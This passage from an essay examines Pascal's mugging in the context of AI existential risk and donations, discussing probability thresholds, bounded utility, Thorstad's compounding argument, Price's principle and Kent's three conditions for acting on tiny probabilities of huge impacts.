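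The same thing happens with donations. Greaves and MacAskill suggested that $1 billion of carefully targeted spending would plausibly have at least a one in 100,000 chance of averting an existential catastrophe from AI. If the effect is proportional to the money, $1,000 has a one in 100 billion chance. Under Borel's threshold, a gift of less than $100 million would have too small a chance to count, so a single donor with $1 billion should give it, but twenty donors with $50 million each should keep their money. Under Monton's threshold, any gift over five cents would count.

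A threshold also gives people a reason to choose numbers just below it. In 1939 the physicist Enrico Fermi dismissed a nuclear chain reaction as a remote possibility. When Isidor Rabi asked what he meant by remote, Fermi said ten per cent. Rabi replied that ten per cent wasn't remote if it meant they might die of it. If Fermi had expected that answer, he could have said one in ten million, and Rabi could not easily have proved him wrong.

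One could cap how much any outcome is worth, as Nordhaus did for the end of all consumption, instead of ignoring small probabilities. Past some point, the mugger then can't make up for a lower probability by promising more. For example, suppose the value of n happy lives is 1 − 1/n², which approaches 1 but never reaches it. Ten lives are worth 0.99, while a 90% chance of any larger number is worth less than 0.9. Someone with these values would choose ten happy lives for certain over a 90% chance of a galaxy full of them. With a formula that approached its cap more slowly, such choices would arise only at larger numbers of lives, but they would still arise.

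Some drawback of this kind looks unavoidable. Suppose you can save one life for certain, and are then offered a 99% chance of saving a million. That seems better. You can then multiply the number of lives by a million again in return for another 1% cut in your chance of success, and so on. After about 3,700 of these trades, your chance is below one in 10 quadrillion, the probability Pascal gives to the mugger keeping his promise. To avoid ending up there, you have to either refuse one of the trades, giving up a millionfold gain to avoid a slight loss of probability, or deny that a series of improvements adds up to an improvement. Setting a threshold is a way of refusing one trade. Rejecting premise 5 therefore has a drawback, though it isn't clear that this is worse than paying the mugger.

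### How many small probabilities can you use?

Thorstad doesn't think people who want to protect the long-term future can easily avoid the thresholds. He thinks they might be able to say once, but not a dozen times, that a doubtful claim deserves at least a small probability. Their highest estimates need several doubtful claims to be true, including claims about the time of perils, the number of future people and the correct moral theory. Each time they rely on a small probability, the estimate shrinks.

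Suppose a $1 billion programme has a 1 in 100,000 chance of averting a catastrophe, and the enormous payoff depends on six further claims, each with a 1% chance of being true. The combined probability is 10⁻⁵ × 10⁻¹², or 10⁻¹⁷, which is below even Monton's threshold. With twelve such claims, it would be 10⁻²⁹.

As with the time of perils, multiplying the claims' probabilities gives too low an answer if one development could make several of them true together. Without a threshold, even a very small probability may not be small enough to prevent the mugging. If the future could hold Bostrom's 10⁵² lives, a probability of 10⁻²⁹ still gives an expected 10²³ lives.

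Thorstad's argument is strongest against the enormous numbers. An extinction would kill everyone alive today whether or not humanity would otherwise have had a long, safe future, so their share of the stakes doesn't depend on those six claims.

### A high risk can still be a mugging

In *Big Bang, Low Bar*, Price (2023) defends the principle that the worse a possible disaster is, the less likely it has to be before we can ignore it. He was responding to a *Nature* editorial that urged people to stop talking about an AI doomsday. He raises Pascal's mugging as an objection to his own principle, since a big enough claimed disaster might seem to prohibit almost anything. He calls this a reasonable point but says it isn't relevant to AI, because the probabilities people claim for an AI disaster are "very far from tiny".

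This is a fair reply to someone who says that AI risk is a one in 10 quadrillion fantasy. But suppose astronomers announce a 50% chance that a comet will destroy the Earth, and a man in the street offers to sing it off course for $20. The risk is large, but the chance that his song will make any difference is tiny, so if he justifies his fee by the number of lives at stake, his offer is still a Pascal's mugging.

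So a high probability of an AI catastrophe doesn't by itself justify any particular request for money. A reader might think that AI has a 10% chance of killing everyone and that a certain charity has a one in a trillion chance of preventing it. But a small chance of making a difference doesn't show that a cause is a mugging, because a single donor usually has little effect on any large project, including clearly worthwhile ones. It makes sense to ask first whether the whole project has a reasonable chance of working, and then what one more donation adds.

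The floor puts no lower limit on how much an action reduces the risk, but the size of the risk sets an upper limit. If AI had only a one in a billion chance of causing extinction, even a perfect safety programme couldn't reduce the risk by more than that. So it still matters whether someone is justified in claiming a figure of one in a million, even though the answer doesn't settle what to fund.

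### Kent's three conditions

Kent discussed the mugging in April 2026, in the essay where he recalled his colleagues' resistance to multiplying probabilities by stakes. He writes p for the probability of a hypothesis and I for its impact. Before an enormous value of p × I sways anyone, he wants at least three things:

- a lower bound on p that people can be confident in
- an upper bound on I
- a survey of other hypotheses for which p × I is as large or larger

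An upper bound on the stakes stops the mugger from raising them indefinitely, but the bound can be hard to choose. For example, Kent mentions a limit of 2 × 10⁻⁵ on the chance that a collider would destroy the Earth. That limit allows about 10⁵ expected deaths if only people now alive count, but roughly 10¹³ if future people count too.

One cautious way to apply the condition is to ask whether a proposal is still worthwhile counting only people alive today. With 8 billion people, a one in 100,000 chance of averting extinction would save 80,000 lives in expectation. At a cost of $1 billion, that is $12,500 per life, far below the $10 million US regulators use as the value of a life. If Greaves and MacAskill's suggested chance is right, a government could fund the work without giving any weight to future generations. If the chance were 10,000 times lower, the cost would be $125 million per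 life, and the case would depend on people who don't exist yet. By the same standard, removing the entire risk from the teacups would be worth about $80.

The survey of rival hypotheses matters because money can be spent only once. Someone who gives everything to the first mugger has nothing left for a later stranger who has actual evidence. All threats of human extinction put the same future at stake, so when a funder compares asteroids, pandemics and AI, the size of that future cancels out and only the chance of making a difference per dollar remains. But the survey needs the upper bound to work, because without it a mugger who loses the comparison can promise to save a thousand times as many people.

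Kent's own proposal is a good test of his conditions. He wants a larger research effort to find laws beyond quantum theory. He thinks that physicists may discover such laws, that the laws could make computers far more powerful, and that humanity would be better off if people discovered them before AI did.

Kent gives numbers for p. He puts the chance that measurements beyond standard quantum theory exist at 10%, that they make computers much more powerful in theory at 4%, and that they do so in the medium term at 1%. These are his considered opinions, not lower bounds. He also reports a bet with another physicist, Renato Renner, who has staked 100 cases of wine to Kent's one that physics will not go beyond standard quantum measurement theory by 2040. If each thinks the bet favors him, Kent must put the chance that it will above about 1%, and Renner must put it below.

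Kent doesn't give an upper bound on I, and his table describes the impact only in words, as a "technological and AI revolution". He asks where his hypothesis would rank among known and hypothetical existential risks, but says he has no definitive answers. He also says credences a thousand times smaller than his would still give very large values of p × I and justify the research, unless worries about Pascal's mugging mean that the impact should count for much less. This is a large exception, because those worries were the reason for having conditions.

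The proposal still isn't a mugging. Even a thousandth of 1% is one in 100,000, and physicists can test many of the ideas behind it. The effect of funding is less certain. Suppose, using invented figures, that extra research has a 10% chance of letting people find the new physics before AI does, and that finding it first has a 10% chance of leading to a better future. With Kent's 1%, the chance of success is one in 10,000, and with the reduced credence it is one in 10 million. But the research could also do harm by giving AI developers much more powerful computers before anyone knows how to control the result. Kent's three conditions don't cover this because they concern the size of p × I. A fourth condition should be that the proposed action moves p in the right direction.

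### Stories invented to get money

Some people will invent catastrophes to get resources. Bostrom's mugger is an extreme case. He asks Pascal how likely he is to deliver a promised reward, and only then chooses a reward large enough to outweigh the low probability. Anyone known to pay in such cases can expect more people to make similar claims.

If frauds would tell the same story whether or not it was true, hearing it from them shouldn't change how likely you think it is. Hearing a story that frauds tell more often than honest people do should make you *less* inclined to believe it.

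Price recommends relying on the expertise of the people who raise the concern. He needs some such filter because he sets a very low limit on acceptable risk. His crude upper limit for AI is the accident rate of commercial aviation, about one serious accident in 10 million flights. In the illustrative ranges given earlier, the floors for AI, the collider, hostile aliens and the simulation all exceed that limit at their high ends.

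His example of experts who deserved a hearing is the booster rocket engineers who warned against launching the space shuttle *Challenger* in 1986. Six months earlier, they had predicted that the rubber seals could fail. The night before the launch, they argued for hours that it was too cold. NASA officials were appalled at the suggestion of a delay, the engineers' own managers overruled them, and all seven astronauts died. The engineers had based their warning on data about seals and temperatures, not on exaggerating the size of the disaster, and they had asked for a specific step that would have helped, which was to wait for warmer weather.

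Expertise is harder to recognise in AI, as Price admits. No one has built the system people fear, and major scientists are on both sides. Motives are also mixed. The *Nature* editorial suggested that talk of all-powerful machines helps technology companies by attracting investment and weakening the case for regulation. Price objects that this attacks people's motives, but motives matter here as they did with mirror bacteria. A company has something to gain from being believed when it says that its product might end the world and that it needs more money to build the product safely.

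A funder can assess applicants without deciding who is sincere. She can ask each one for the mechanism of the claimed catastrophe, evidence that the proposed work would interrupt it, and a result that would lead the applicant to ask for less. She can also fix the value of preventing extinction before anyone applies, so that no applicant can raise it after hearing the probability she assigns.
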